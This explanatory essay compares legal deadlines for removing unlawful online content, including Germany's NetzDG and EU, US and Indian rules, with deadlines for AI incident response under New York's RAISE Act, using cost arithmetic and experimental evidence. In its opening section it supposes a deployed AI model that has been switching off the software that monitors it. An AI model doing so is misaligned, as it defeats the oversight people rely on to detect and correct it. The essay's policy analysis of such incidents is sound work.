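# What deadlines for removing online content teach about rules for fast response to AI incidents

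## The parts of a deadline rule

A deadline rule is a legal duty to complete a stated action within a fixed time after a stated event. Since 2017 several governments have required online platforms to remove unlawful content within periods ranging from one hour to seven days. Legislators have begun to set similar deadlines for companies that develop AI models. Most of these are for reporting dangerous incidents, though some proposals would also set a deadline for repairing or withdrawing a model. The older content laws offer some evidence about how short deadlines affect the people who must meet them.

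Suppose a Facebook user in Germany reported a post showing a swastika in 2018. German criminal law bans the symbols of unconstitutional organisations, with exceptions for uses such as teaching and news reporting. The Bundestag's *Act to Improve Enforcement of the Law in Social Networks* (NetzDG, 2017) gave platforms 24 hours from receipt of a complaint to remove "manifestly unlawful" content. Within that time, Facebook had to decide whether the post was propaganda or fell under an exception.

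Suppose that in 2027 engineers at an AI company discover that one of their models, already in use by customers, has been switching off the software that monitors it. They do not yet know why, or whether anyone has been harmed. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley. The act gives developers of the most advanced models 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident" to a state office. The engineers have to work out whether this is one. The broader term "AI incident" covers any event in which an AI model causes serious harm or behaves in a way that creates a serious risk of it.

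### Six elements

Both companies face a rule with the same six elements: a trigger, a length of time, a required action, a standard of judgement, a penalty, and a remedy for mistakes. Four content laws show how differently legislators can define these elements. The NetzDG applied to social networks with at least two million registered users in Germany. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/784* (2021) covers terrorist content. The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) covers intimate images published without the consent of the person shown, and its removal duty took effect on 19 May 2026, as the law-firm blog Inside Privacy reported. India's rules, amended in February 2026, cover many kinds of unlawful content.

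| Element | Germany: NetzDG, as passed in 2017 | EU: terrorist content regulation | US: TAKE IT DOWN Act | India: 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Complaint | Removal order from a national authority | Valid request from the person shown, or their representative | Court order or reasoned government notice; for intimate images, a complaint |
| Length | 24 hours if manifestly unlawful; otherwise generally 7 days | 1 hour | 48 hours | 3 hours; 2 hours for intimate images |
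| Required action | Remove or block | Remove or block throughout the EU | Remove, with reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies | Remove or block |
| Who judges the content | Platform | Authority | Platform | Court or official; platform for complaints |
| Penalty | Fine of up to €50 million | Up to 4% of global turnover for systematic or persistent failure | Civil penalties | Possible loss of immunity for users' content |
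| Remedy for mistakes | Reasons for the decision; no clear independent appeal | Review by a second authority, courts, reinstatement | No appeal procedure for the uploader | Court challenge |

The trigger is the event that starts the clock. In a complaint-triggered law, a private complaint starts it, and the platform itself must judge whether the content is unlawful. The NetzDG and the TAKE IT DOWN Act are both complaint-triggered, but the American statute is much stricter about who may complain. Only the person in the image or an authorised representative can start the 48 hours, and the request must include a signature, enough information to locate the image, and a statement of good-faith belief that it was published without consent. In an order-triggered law, such as the EU regulation, an authority has already judged the content, and the clock starts when the platform receives a removal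 order, a binding instruction to take down or block specified content. India's rules contain both types. Vikaspedia's *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules*, a page on an Indian public information portal, lists three hours for court orders and government notices, and two hours for complaints about nudity, sexual acts, impersonation or morphed images.

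A company's own discovery can also be the trigger, as it is for the AI developer in the example. The company then has some control over when the deadline begins. Under the statute text on the New York State Senate's website, the deadline starts either when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred or when it learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has occurred. If only the determination counted, a developer could delay the start of the deadline by leaving its investigation open.

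The time limit is the easiest part of a deadline rule to compare across laws and probably the easiest to misread. Under the EU regulation, the authority has already written a statement of reasons and supplied the exact web address, so the platform has one hour only to carry out a decision. Under the NetzDG, the platform had to make the decision as well within its 24 hours. Many time limits are also flexible. The NetzDG's seven-day limit applied only "generally": a platform could take longer if the lawfulness of a post depended on whether a factual claim was false, or if it referred the question to a recognised self-regulation body and agreed to accept the answer. It could also agree with the police or prosecutors to extend the 24-hour limit. The Future of Free Speech (2023), a free-expression research group, describes this final text as more flexible than the "rather strict" draft. In the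 EU, the hour does not begin while compliance is impossible for reasons outside the platform's control, or while the order contains manifest errors that the authority has not yet corrected. Except in emergencies, an authority must also send a platform information about the procedure at least 12 hours before issuing its first order to that platform.

India shortened all its limits. The law firm Nishith Desai Associates reports in *AI Generated Content and Combating Deepfakes* (2026) that the limit fell from 36 hours to three for court orders and government notices, from 24 hours to two for intimate images, and from 15 days to seven for general user grievances.

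A company often has to do more than one thing before the deadline. The NetzDG required a platform to remove a post, store it as evidence for ten weeks, and give both the complainant and the user reasons for the decision. The EU regulation requires the platform to tell the authority when it removed the material and to keep a copy for six months, which also allows the material to be restored. The American duty to look for copies covers only "known identical" ones, so its wording excludes cropped or recoloured versions.

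The standard of judgement determines what someone has to decide, and how sure they have to be, before the duty to act applies. Some standards are much harder to apply than others. Tworek and Leerssen (2019), in *An Analysis of Germany's NetzDG Law*, count 22 existing criminal statutes that the NetzDG made platforms enforce, including incitement to hatred, insult, defamation and forgery of data. A moderator can recognise some of these offences at sight, but defamation may depend on facts that nobody at the platform knows. Under the EU regulation, the authority makes the legal assessment and the platform mainly checks that it can execute the order. The RAISE Act requires a "reasonable belief" rather than certainty, and a developer can form one well before it understands what went wrong.

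Any standard will produce errors when people apply it quickly. A false positive is a harmless item wrongly treated as harmful, such as the teacher's photograph if the moderator mistakes it for propaganda. Over-removal occurs when a platform removes lawful content because it is under a legal duty or fears one. The two overlap, but a platform that misreads its own nudity policy and deletes a painting has produced a false positive, which is over-removal only if a legal duty played some part in the decision.

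Headline fines can be a poor guide to the penalty for a single late or wrong decision. The NetzDG set a ceiling of €5 million and applied a clause of German law that multiplies it by ten for companies, hence the €50 million that Tworek and Leerssen report. But The Future of Free Speech notes that only systematic failure could lead to a sanction, and the Federal Office of Justice had to obtain a court ruling that a post still online was unlawful before it could rely on that. The EU's headline fine, 4% of turnover, also applies to systematic or persistent failure, although member states may punish individual breaches less severely. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, enforces a duty to "reasonably comply". India's penalty has no fixed amount. A platform that misses a deadline may lose its safe harbour, the immunity from liability for what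 its users post, and the consequences depend on the cases that follow.

A rule can also penalize platforms for leaving unlawful material up but not for removing lawful material. The TAKE IT DOWN Act protects a platform from claims over good-faith removal of an apparently unlawful image, even if the image turns out to have been lawful. Similarly, under India's rules, a platform does not lose its immunity by removing material in compliance with them. The text of the EU regulation is more balanced: member states must penalize failure to reinstate material after a successful review as well as failure to remove it, and the preamble states that they should avoid penalties that encourage the removal of material that is not terrorist content.

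The last part is the remedy, which is what a person can do after a mistake. The EU procedure is the most detailed of the four. If an authority in one member state orders a platform based in another to remove a post, the platform or the user has 48 hours to request a review by the authority in the platform's home state. That authority then has 72 hours to decide. If it finds a serious or manifest violation of the regulation or of fundamental rights, the order lapses and the platform must restore the post immediately. Both the platform and the user can also go to court. German users received reasons for decisions, but Tworek and Leerssen found no clear mechanism for independent redress in the NetzDG as passed. The American statute gives uploaders no procedure for contesting a removal.

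### Reporting, containment, patch and rollback

Deadline rules nearly always require platforms to remove content in some way. An AI developer might have to do any of four different things, and the example of the model that switches off its monitoring software shows how demanding each one is.

Reporting an incident gives an authority information but does not by itself change the model. *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, an article from the insurance and risk-management publisher IRMI, lists what a report under the Act must include: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. The engineers could write all of this without knowing what caused the incident.

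Containment is a quick, temporary restriction that limits harm while engineers study the cause. Here they might cut the model's access to the monitoring controls or suspend the service for the affected customers. They need to know where the danger is before they do this, but they can work out its cause later.

A patch is a change to a model or its surrounding software meant to remove a specific fault, so engineers first have to find the fault. It might lie in the model's training, in the permissions that the surrounding program gives the model, or in the monitoring tool. Each would need a different repair, and the engineers would then have to test whether the repair worked and whether it broke anything else.

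Rollback means replacing a deployed model or setting with an earlier version. A company can do this without knowing what caused the fault, if the earlier version still runs and does not have the same fault. Customers then lose the newer version's improvements, which may include fixes for older problems.

So far legislators have mostly chosen reporting. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks for advanced AI through June 2026. Many require incident reporting, with deadlines such as New York's 72 hours or tiers based on severity. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have required the ability to shut a model down completely, but the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York omit that requirement.

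### Two questions for the content laws

It is hard to tell whether short deadlines caused the harms that critics attribute to them, because legislators rarely change a deadline alone. Before the NetzDG took effect, critics predicted that platforms would remove too much. According to Tworek and Leerssen, the critics reasoned that judging a complaint properly takes legal expertise, knowledge of German and often some investigation, so a platform with little time and facing heavy fines would find it cheaper to grant most complaints whatever their merits. The deadline is only one part of that argument. In India, the government cut the time for acting on official notices from 36 hours to three, and on the same day obliged large platforms to block exact copies of previously removed material automatically, as Sinha (2026) recounts in *India's Opposition Party Takes Meta's Automated Takedowns to Court*.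 If wrongful removals rose afterwards, either change could be responsible. The automation duty is now being challenged in the Delhi High Court, which has adjourned one of the cases until 18 January 2027.

If platforms removed lawful posts because they had to judge many complaints quickly and faced penalties only for leaving content up, then a deadline for AI incident response should worry us to the extent that it puts developers in a similar position. That depends as much on the action the rule requires as on the number of hours it allows. A developer that files a mistaken report wastes some of an official's time, but one that withdraws a sound model by mistake takes it away from everyone who was using it lawfully.

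## How a short clock and one-sided penalties change a decision

A short deadline can lead a platform to remove lawful posts, and so can a penalty that applies only to leaving posts up. They do so in different ways, which simple arithmetic can help to distinguish.

### The removal threshold

Suppose a platform receives a complaint about a post that none of its staff have read. Let p be the chance that the post is unlawful. Let F be the expected penalty for leaving up an unlawful post, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of being fined for it. Let V be what the platform loses by removing a lawful post, such as advertising income or the writer's goodwill.

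If the platform leaves the post up, its average loss is p × F. If it removes the post, its average loss is (1 − p) × V. Removal is therefore cheaper when

p × F > (1 − p) × V, which is the same as p > V / (V + F).

With V at €5 and F at €500, the threshold is 5/505, or about 1%. A platform that considered only its own costs would remove a post that was 98% likely to be lawful. If V and F were equal, the threshold would be 50%, and the platform would remove only posts that were more likely unlawful than not.

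V covers only the platform's losses. A user whose post is wrongly removed may lose far more than €5, but this does not affect the calculation unless the user can make the platform pay for it, and few try. Fiala and Husovec (2022), in *Using experimental evidence to improve delegated enforcement*, cite figures showing that users often contest fewer than 1% of removals. They also point to a case where V seems to be large. European law lets people ask search engines to delist certain results about them, and Google disputes many of these requests, including in court. Missing results make a search engine worse, so Google has a commercial reason to resist.

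F is harder to estimate. Since the NetzDG punished only systematic failure, one more unlawful post would barely change the chance of the €50 million maximum fine. If it raised that chance by one in 100,000, F would be €500 and the threshold about 1%. If it raised it by one in 10 million, F would be €5 and the threshold 50%. These guesses lead to opposite predictions for most complaints, and it is hard to know in advance which is better. The removal figures that platforms published in Germany can be used to check.

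The platform could also pay someone to read the post. If 20% of complaints are valid, removing a post unread costs the platform 0.8 × €5, or €4 on average. A review that costs more than €4 is then not worth paying for, however long the deadline. One-sided penalties can therefore cause over-removal even without a deadline. A deadline makes a difference when a review costs less than €4 but staff don't have time to do it.

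A similar threshold applies to an AI developer deciding whether to report a possible incident, with the loss from a needless report in place of V.

### A thousand complaints

Suppose 1,000 complaints arrive at once, 20% of them are valid, and the platform's staff can review 300 a day without making mistakes. V is still €5, F is still €500, and a review costs less than €4.

Under a 24-hour limit, staff review 300 posts and have 700 left when time runs out. Each of those has a 20% chance of being unlawful, far above the 1% threshold, so the platform removes all 700, including about 560 lawful ones. Under a seven-day limit, staff finish on the fourth day and the platform removes no lawful posts.

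Sorting the complaints first would help less than one might expect. If a quick glance at a post lowered the chance that it was unlawful from 20% to 5%, the platform would still remove it. The platform would keep the post up only if the glance brought the chance below 1%, which seems unlikely for an offence like defamation.

The longer limit has a drawback too. Under the 24-hour rule, all 200 unlawful posts are gone after a day. Under the seven-day rule, staff find about 60 on the first day, and the other 140 stay up longer, some by more than two days.

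The result also depends on how many complaints are valid, and the 20% used here is an assumption. Fiala and Husovec review studies of copyright notices in which researchers found legal problems with 28% of requests in one sample from Google and 37% in another. Those counts cover only the more basic defects, so the true share of unfounded notices was probably higher. If 70% of the thousand complaints were valid, the 24-hour limit would lead to the removal of about 210 lawful posts instead of 560.

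The example so far assumes that all the complaints arrive at once. If 1,000 arrive every day, the seven-day limit eventually stops helping. Staff still review 300 posts a day, so the backlog grows by 700 a day, and the first unreviewed posts reach their limit on the ninth day. From the tenth day, the platform removes 700 posts a day unread, about 560 of them lawful, as it would under a 24-hour limit. This continues unless the platform hires enough staff to review 1,000 posts a day or receives fewer complaints.

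Real complaints presumably arrive in a steady flow with occasional surges, for instance after a terrorist attack or during an election campaign. A longer deadline lets a platform spread the work of a surge over several days instead of employing extra staff who have little to do for the rest of the year. With seven days, a platform could clear the single batch of 1,000 by reviewing 143 a day. But a longer deadline won't solve the problem if the platform has too few staff for an ordinary week.

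### A laboratory test

People may not behave as this arithmetic predicts. In 2018 and 2019, Fiala and Husovec tested the effect of one-sided penalties in a game played by 148 students at Tilburg University in the Netherlands. They did not tell the students that the game had anything to do with online content. One player, playing the provider, had 15 seconds to decide whether a maze had a path through it. Answering "yes" stood for taking a post down and "no" for keeping it up. Half the mazes had a solution, so half the "posts" were unlawful. The other player, playing the post's creator, had 30 seconds to study the same maze, because creators usually know their own material better than platforms do.

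The payoffs, in tokens worth 20 euro cents each, imitated the position of a platform that faces liability only for what it leaves up.

| Event | Effect on the provider | Effect on the creator |
|---|---|---|
| Start of each round | 10 tokens | 10 tokens |
| Provider takes a post down, rightly or wrongly | None | Loses 4 |
| Provider keeps an unlawful post up | 10 percentage points more risk of losing all earnings from that set of five rounds | None |
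| Creator files a counter-notice | 25% chance that it gets through; the provider then loses 1 unless it changes its answer | Pays 2 |
| Creator wins before the dispute body (second version only) | Pays 8 | Pays a fee of 5, receives 8 and recovers the 4 lost |

A provider could earn at most 50 tokens in a set of five rounds, so each wrong "keep" cost up to 5 tokens on average. A wrong takedown cost almost nothing. F was therefore about 5 and V was close to zero, so the removal threshold was also close to zero. A provider who was unsure about a maze and wanted only to earn money should have taken the post down every time.

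The students moved partway in that direction. Each played 30 rounds, swapping roles after every five, and Fiala and Husovec based their main results on the last 15, when everyone knew the game. In those rounds, providers in the version without a dispute body chose takedown in 65% of decisions. They got 42% of decisions wrong, and 72% of those errors were takedowns of lawful posts. In the first 15 rounds, they had got only 28% wrong, and 59% of those errors were wrongful takedowns. Experience made providers less accurate, apparently because they learned that wrongful takedowns carried no penalty. Creators learned to contest fewer takedowns, going from 20% in the first half to 12% in the second, when only one provider changed an answer after a counter-notice.

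For 76 of the students, the second half of the game included an outside dispute body. A creator whose counter-notice had failed could pay 5 tokens to complain to it. If the provider had been wrong, the body reversed the decision and the provider paid the creator 8 tokens. For a provider who expected a complaint, V was now about 8 and F about 5, which raised the threshold from almost zero to roughly 60%.

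Providers were less inclined to remove posts in the version with the dispute body. They chose takedown in 48% of decisions, and wrongful takedowns fell from 30% of all decisions to 19%. Creators contested 44% of takedowns, up from 12%. When a counter-notice got through, providers changed their answer in 17 of 30 cases. Creators took 90 disputes to the body and won 58. In the end, 75% of posts had the right outcome, compared with 58% in the version without the body. Providers earned less and creators earned more, but their combined earnings did not change significantly.

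Most of the rise in correct outcomes from 58% to 75% came from the rulings of the dispute body, which Fiala and Husovec programmed never to make a mistake. The providers' own first decisions were wrong 37% of the time instead of 42%, which is not a statistically significant difference. They became clearly more accurate only on the easier mazes. On the difficult ones they were right 55% of the time, about as often as before. The rise is also smaller when the comparison follows the same students over time. They reached the right outcome in 70% of cases before the dispute body was introduced and 75% after, which is not a significant change either. The experiment gives good evidence that making providers pay for wrongful takedowns reduces their bias towards removal, but much weaker evidence that they will judge hard cases better, which they may be unable to do in 15 seconds.

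Fiala and Husovec also warn that heavier penalties for wrongful removal could make platforms leave unlawful material up. Providers wrongly kept 18% of posts with the dispute body and 12% without it, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The European Commission included a similar arrangement in its proposal for the Digital Services Act, the EU's general law on online platforms. Users could take disputes to certified outside bodies, and a platform that lost would reimburse their costs.

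All the providers in the main experiment had the same 15 seconds, so it did not measure the effect of the deadline. Fiala and Husovec also ran a small online survey in which 48 people solved the mazes with a limit of either 15 or 30 seconds. Those with more time scored significantly better. They are cautious about the size of the advantage, and the survey had no creators or one-sided penalties, so it supports only the conclusion that people judge less accurately when they have less time.

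### Unfounded notices sent to real providers

Several researchers have tested actual companies by sending them complaints that a careful reader should have rejected.

*The Multatuli Project* (Nas, 2004) describes a test by the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom. The group opened accounts with ten internet providers in the Netherlands and uploaded an 1871 text by Multatuli, one of the country's most famous authors, with a statement that the work was in the public domain. Posing as a legal adviser, the group then complained from a free Hotmail address that an invented society owned the copyright. Seven providers took the text down, one of them within three hours. Of the three that left it up, one was the only provider of the ten to show any sign of having looked at the page, another refused because it could not verify who had sent the complaint, and the third apparently never dealt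 with the complaint.

These providers faced no fixed deadline, but under the European law of the time they risked liability if they didn't act "expeditiously" once they knew of apparently illegal content. That vague pressure may have contributed to the removals. The 70% figure may also overstate how often providers remove lawful content in ordinary cases. Most of the providers warned the customer first, but the customer, whom Bits of Freedom had invented, never replied. A real customer could have pointed out that Multatuli died in 1887 and his work was out of copyright.

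Nas also recounts a smaller test from 2003, in which three Oxford researchers posted part of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* with one British and one American provider, then complained on behalf of a foundation that did not exist. The British company removed the page within 24 hours. The American company first asked the complainant to declare that he was acting in good faith, as US copyright law requires, and the researchers ended the test there. The test covered only one company in each country, so the difference could be chance, but it is consistent with the idea that a small burden on complainants discourages false complaints.

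*Intermediary Liability in India* (Dara, 2011) describes a similar test under a fixed deadline, run for the Centre for Internet and Society, a research organisation in Bangalore. Indian rules issued that April gave companies 36 hours to act on a complaint or risk losing their immunity for users' content. Dara sent flawed notices to seven prominent companies, and six removed the material. Some removed much more than he had asked for. One news site received a complaint about a single reader's comment on the campaign for Telangana, a proposed new state within India, and deleted all 15 comments under the article. A search engine received a complaint about the home pages of three gambling-related websites. Its lawyers replied that the rules did not apply to search engines, but it removed every page of all three sites, one of which only published papers on the mathematics of gambling.

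Only one company, an online shop, refused outright. Dara had asked it to withdraw a brand of nappies, claiming that nappies can cause rashes and so "harm minors". The shop's lawyers called the notice frivolous and threatened legal action. Another news site deleted a reader's comment about legalising gambling, along with seven more comments below it, but rejected a complaint about one of its own articles on the subject. Dara concludes that companies concentrate their legal effort on the content that matters most to them commercially. The threshold formula would predict this, since V is larger for a site's own journalism than for a stranger's comment. Dara concedes, however, that the complaint about the article was a poor test, because the rules did not cover a company's own articles.

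Dara partly blames the 36-hour limit, arguing that companies comply mechanically when they lack time or information, but his own timings make that doubtful. The search engine answered after 120 hours, and another search engine removed its links after seven days. He noticed the deletion of the 15 comments after about 72 hours, and at a third news site he found two comments gone only after 12 days. Companies that miss a deadline by days and still remove lawful material do not seem to be rushing to meet it. Fear of liability and vague rules about what was unlawful explain their behaviour at least as well. The count of six may also be slightly too high, because one company may have been getting its search results from another in the sample, which would mean a single decision produced two removals.

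Companies sometimes remove too little. Copyright Evidence's *Perel and Elkin-Koren (2017)*, an entry in an online catalogue of copyright research, summarises a test in Israel in which researchers uploaded specially made clips and tracked what happened to them. Half of the video-sharing sites removed infringing material after receiving a notice, but only 12.5% of the image-sharing sites did. The researchers also found some removals of lawful material, though the summary gives no rate. Many of these sites seem to have ignored complaints altogether, including valid ones, which is reasonable for a company that thinks F is small.

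None of these researchers compared two deadlines under otherwise similar rules, so their tests show how liability affects companies' decisions but don't measure the separate effect of the deadline. The tests are also small and old, and they mostly concern copyright and gambling. Large platforms now have far more staff and automated tools than a Dutch hosting company had in 2004.

### What speed is worth

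Governments have good reason to want fast removal, since people keep seeing an unlawful post until it comes down. Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, measured how long illegal posts stayed online on five platforms and simulated how much less the posts would spread if they were removed faster.

Their data came from a public database in which the Digital Services Act requires platforms to record their moderation decisions. They took about 512,600 records from 2024 in which a platform had given illegality as its reason, and counted the time from the day of posting to the day of removal. They then fitted a survival curve, which gives the share of posts still online after a given time:

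P(t) = e^(−t/τ)

Here t is the time since posting, and τ (tau) is the average delay before removal. About 37% of the posts are still up after τ days, and about 14% after 2τ days. The curve assumes that a post has the same chance of removal every day, however long it has been online. On TikTok, where τ was about six days, that chance is roughly 15% a day. I calculated the percentages below from the formula.

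| Platform | Records | Average delay (τ) | Still up after 1 day | After 7 days | After 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 90,409 | 6 days | 85% | 31% | 1% |
| Facebook | 8,613 | 31 days | 97% | 80% | 38% |
| Instagram | 3,005 | 87 days | 99% | 92% | 71% |
| Snapchat | 2,142 | 136 days | 99% | 95% | 80% |
| YouTube | 408,400 | 286 days | over 99% | 98% | 90% |

These averages do not rank the platforms fairly. More than 90% of YouTube's records concern copyright, where the average delay was 276 days, but its average for hate speech was 12 days, close to TikTok's 10. Platforms also attribute more than 99% of their removals to breaches of their own terms, which do not require a legal assessment, so these records of content labelled illegal may not be typical. If anything, the estimates are too low, because some posts stayed up much longer than the fitted curve implies and the database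 omits posts that no platform ever removed.

Truong and colleagues ran the simulation on a network of about 10,000 accounts, taken from Twitter data on who follows whom. Simulated users posted messages and reshared what they saw in their feeds, preferring recent, popular and appealing items. About 1% of new messages were illegal. At each step the program removed some of the illegal messages from every feed, at a rate that matched the survival curve for a chosen τ. The researchers tried average delays from two hours to 739 days and compared each with a version with no removals.

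Removing illegal content after an average of nine hours cut its spread by 95% to 100% on every measure. When removal took an average of one day, the number of people who saw the content and the number of times they saw it fell by only about 60%. Removal after a couple of weeks made little difference, and after more than 46 days it made practically none. These figures are a serious argument for short deadlines, because they show that the first day matters far more than the second week.

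Several simplifications make the exact numbers less trustworthy. Truong and colleagues assumed that illegal and lawful posts are equally appealing. If illegal posts are more appealing, delay does more damage than it did in the simulation. The simulated users saw only what the accounts they followed had shared, whereas TikTok and YouTube recommend a lot of material from strangers. The general pattern seems more reliable, and it barely changed when the researchers varied the network or the amount of illegal content.

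Truong and colleagues measured delay from the moment of posting, but a legal deadline runs only from the complaint, so it covers only part of that delay. Most platforms report a median response of under 24 hours after a notice, and in Germany and Austria platforms reported removing 80% of illegal content within 24 hours in 2022. Much of the delay must therefore come before anyone has noticed the post. Suppose complaints arrive on average 30 days after posting. Cutting the response time from seven days to one shortens the total from 37 days to 31, and in the simulation both are too slow to do much good. If complaints arrive within an hour, the same cut shortens the total from about seven days to about one, and many fewer people see the post. A short deadline is most valuable for material that people find and report quickly, while faster detection would do more for the rest.

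Truong and colleagues recommend immediate removal only for obvious cases. For other cases, they suggest that platforms reduce a post's visibility while staff assess it, which is a form of containment. In the example of the thousand complaints, the platform could hide the 700 unread posts after 24 hours, review them by the fourth day and restore the 560 lawful ones. The people who wrote those posts would lose their audience for two or three days instead of permanently. The platform would still need a reason to review the hidden posts, because hiding them removes the risk of a fine and reviewing each one is worth no more than the €4 it was worth before. A rule that allowed temporary hiding would probably need a second deadline, for restoring lawful posts, with a penalty for missing it.

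## Laws that start the clock with a user's complaint

Germany's NetzDG is the most closely studied complaint-triggered law. Researchers have examined the platforms' removal figures, the tone of German tweets, attacks on refugees, and comments that disappeared from news pages. Hateful posts seem to have become somewhat rarer after the law took effect. The largest platforms rejected most of the complaints they received. It is much less clear how many lawful posts platforms removed because of the law, since outside researchers have rarely been able to read the posts removed after complaints.

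### From complaint to decision

*Combating Online Hate Speech* (Andres and Slivko, 2021) describes how users reported a tweet under the German law. Users with a German internet address saw an extra option in the reporting menu, "Covered by Netzwerkdurchsetzungsgesetz" (the law's German name). They then had to pick the section of the criminal code that the tweet had broken and acknowledge that a wrongful report itself broke Twitter's rules. Few people know the criminal code by section, so some users presumably gave up and others guessed.

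The NetzDG deadline began when the platform received the complaint. Most platforms first checked the post against their own worldwide rules and deleted it everywhere if it broke them. They checked it under German criminal law only if it passed, often using a different team, and blocked it only in Germany if they found it illegal. Griffin notes in *New School Speech Regulation and Online Hate Speech* that this order let platforms apply the same rules everywhere and use cheaper procedures. A post removed after a NetzDG complaint may therefore never have been assessed under German law.

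For the legal check, reviewers had to decide whether a post was "manifestly unlawful", which determined whether they had 24 hours or seven days. The statute did not define the term, but the government's explanatory notes to the bill described it as content whose illegality can be established without an in-depth examination. A swastika posted as propaganda would usually qualify, while an allegation that a local politician took bribes would not. Reviewers therefore had to do part of the legal work to find out how much time they had for the rest. *Germany's NetzDG* (Echikson and Knodt, 2018) criticised the government for not clarifying the term or saying what counted as a systematic failure.

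The second of these mattered more, because the fines of up to €50 million applied only to systemic failure. Critics of the law tend to overlook Griffin's point that the NetzDG required platforms to check whether a reported post was unlawful, so a platform that removed everything without checking would arguably have broken the law too. The only fine that had taken legal effect by September 2021 was against Facebook, for a faulty compliance report rather than late removals. That year, parliament gave both complainants and the people who wrote the posts a right to challenge decisions, and access to mediation.

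### What the platforms' figures can settle

The law made platforms publish figures every six months. *NetzDG-Berichte* (Gollatz, Riedl and Pohlmann, 2018) collects the first set, which covers January to June 2018.

| Platform | Posts reported | Removed or blocked | Share removed | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1,704 | 362 | 21.2% | 76.4% of reports handled within 24 hours |
| YouTube | 214,827 | 58,297 | 27.1% | 93.0% of removals within 24 hours |
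| Google+ | 2,769 | 1,277 | 46.1% | 93.8% of removals within 24 hours |
| Twitter | 264,818 | 28,645 | 10.8% | 97.9% of removals within 24 hours |

Gollatz and colleagues give YouTube's total as 241,827, but 58,297 is 27.1% of 214,827, so they probably swapped two digits. Facebook's total is tiny because its complaint form was hard to find and use.

These rates don't show whether platforms removed too much, because nobody knows how many of the complaints were valid. Supporters of the law still took them as evidence against over-removal, since platforms rejected most complaints. Twitter removed 28,645 of the posts reported to it, or 10.8%. If 5% of the reported posts were unlawful, or about 13,200, then at least 15,400 of Twitter's removals, more than half, were of posts that German law allowed. If 20% were unlawful, or about 53,000, then Twitter left at least 24,300 unlawful posts online,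 and every one of its removals could have been correct.

A European monitoring exercise described by Echikson and Knodt offers some indirect evidence about the quality of complaints. Two accredited German organisations flagged posts to Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, which removed 52% of them in December 2016 and 100% about a year later, shortly before the fines took effect. The second round covered only a little over 200 posts, and the platforms may have stopped looking closely at anything from an official source. Still, the gap between the 100% removal rate for specialists and the 11% to 27% rate for complaints under the NetzDG suggests that many ordinary users were reporting posts that were offensive but lawful, or that they simply disagreed with.

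The figures also leave out posts that a platform removed after an ordinary report or found with its own software. If a company had tightened its worldwide rules because of the NetzDG, the extra removals would not appear in the table either. The platforms counted in different ways, and Gollatz and colleagues warn against comparing their figures. Heldt (2019), in *Reading between the lines and the numbers*, considers the first reports an unsuitable basis for developing this law or similar ones.

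These figures are evidence against the most extreme prediction. If platforms had treated each complaint as a serious risk of a €50 million fine, their removal threshold would have been around 1%, and they would have removed almost everything they lacked time to examine. Instead, the three largest left up between 73% and 89% of reported posts. Either they had enough staff to read the complaints, or they expected one mistake to cost them very little. Both are plausible, because platforms hired more reviewers, including lawyers, and because of the rule on systemic failure. Echikson and Knodt conclude that the law did not push platforms to "take down, ask later".

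Some platforms may even have removed too little. Griffin cites a 2020 investigation by the Counter Extremism Project, which campaigns against extremist material. The investigation found that platforms, especially YouTube, often left manifestly illegal posts up after a complaint. Griffin also cites anecdotal reports of spurious complaints that led to blocking, and suggests that over-removal could be rare overall but still fall heavily on particular communities.

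### Effects on hateful posts and on attacks

Two teams of economists used difference-in-differences to test whether the NetzDG changed what people posted. This method compares the change in a group that a law affects with the change over the same period in a similar group that the law affects less or not at all. Anything that influences both groups equally, such as a war in the news, cancels out.

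Andres and Slivko compared Germany with Austria. They took a random sample of Twitter accounts that followed the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) or its Austrian counterpart, the FPÖ, and kept the 1,337 whose location they could establish. Of these, 602 were in Germany and most of the rest were in Austria. They collected about 160,000 tweets on migration and religion from the 18 months before and the 18 months after January 2018. They then used Google's Perspective tool to score each tweet from 0 to 1 on several scales, including toxicity, insult and attacks on someone's identity.

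The average toxicity score fell from 0.45 to 0.42 in the German group and rose from 0.40 to 0.43 in the comparison group, so a simple estimate of the law's effect is a reduction of 0.06. Once Andres and Slivko allowed for differences between individual users, the calendar month and events such as elections, the estimate shrank to 0.02, or about 5% of the average score. Identity attacks fell by slightly more, and threats showed no clear change, perhaps because they were already illegal and easy to act on. The number of hateful tweets fell by roughly 10%, with a wide margin of error. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if the law had begun a year earlier, they found no effect, which makes it less likely that their result reflects an older trend.

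In *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024) compared users within Germany whose tweets had been especially toxic before the law with everyone else. They used 811,332 German-language tweets from 2016 to 2019 that contained the word for "refugee". Toxicity in the first group fell by 19% of the average. When they used AfD followers as the affected group, the fall was only 5%. The smaller figure is probably more reliable, because users selected for unusually harsh tweets in one period tend to be closer to average in the next, even without a change in the law. The AfD comparison avoids this problem, and its result is close to what Andres and Slivko found with a different method.

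The same team then studied violence, using records of 10,080 anti-refugee incidents, most of them damage to refugees' homes, and an estimate of how many people in each German municipality followed the AfD on Facebook. If online hate contributed to attacks, the law should have reduced attacks most where many people had been seeing that hate. Incidents did fall slightly more in those places, by a further 1% for each standard deviation (a measure of how much municipalities typically differ) in AfD followers per head. The effect was twice as large for attacks by several people as for attacks by one person, and surveys showed no improvement in attitudes towards refugees. Jiménez Durán and colleagues infer that the law made attacks harder to coordinate.

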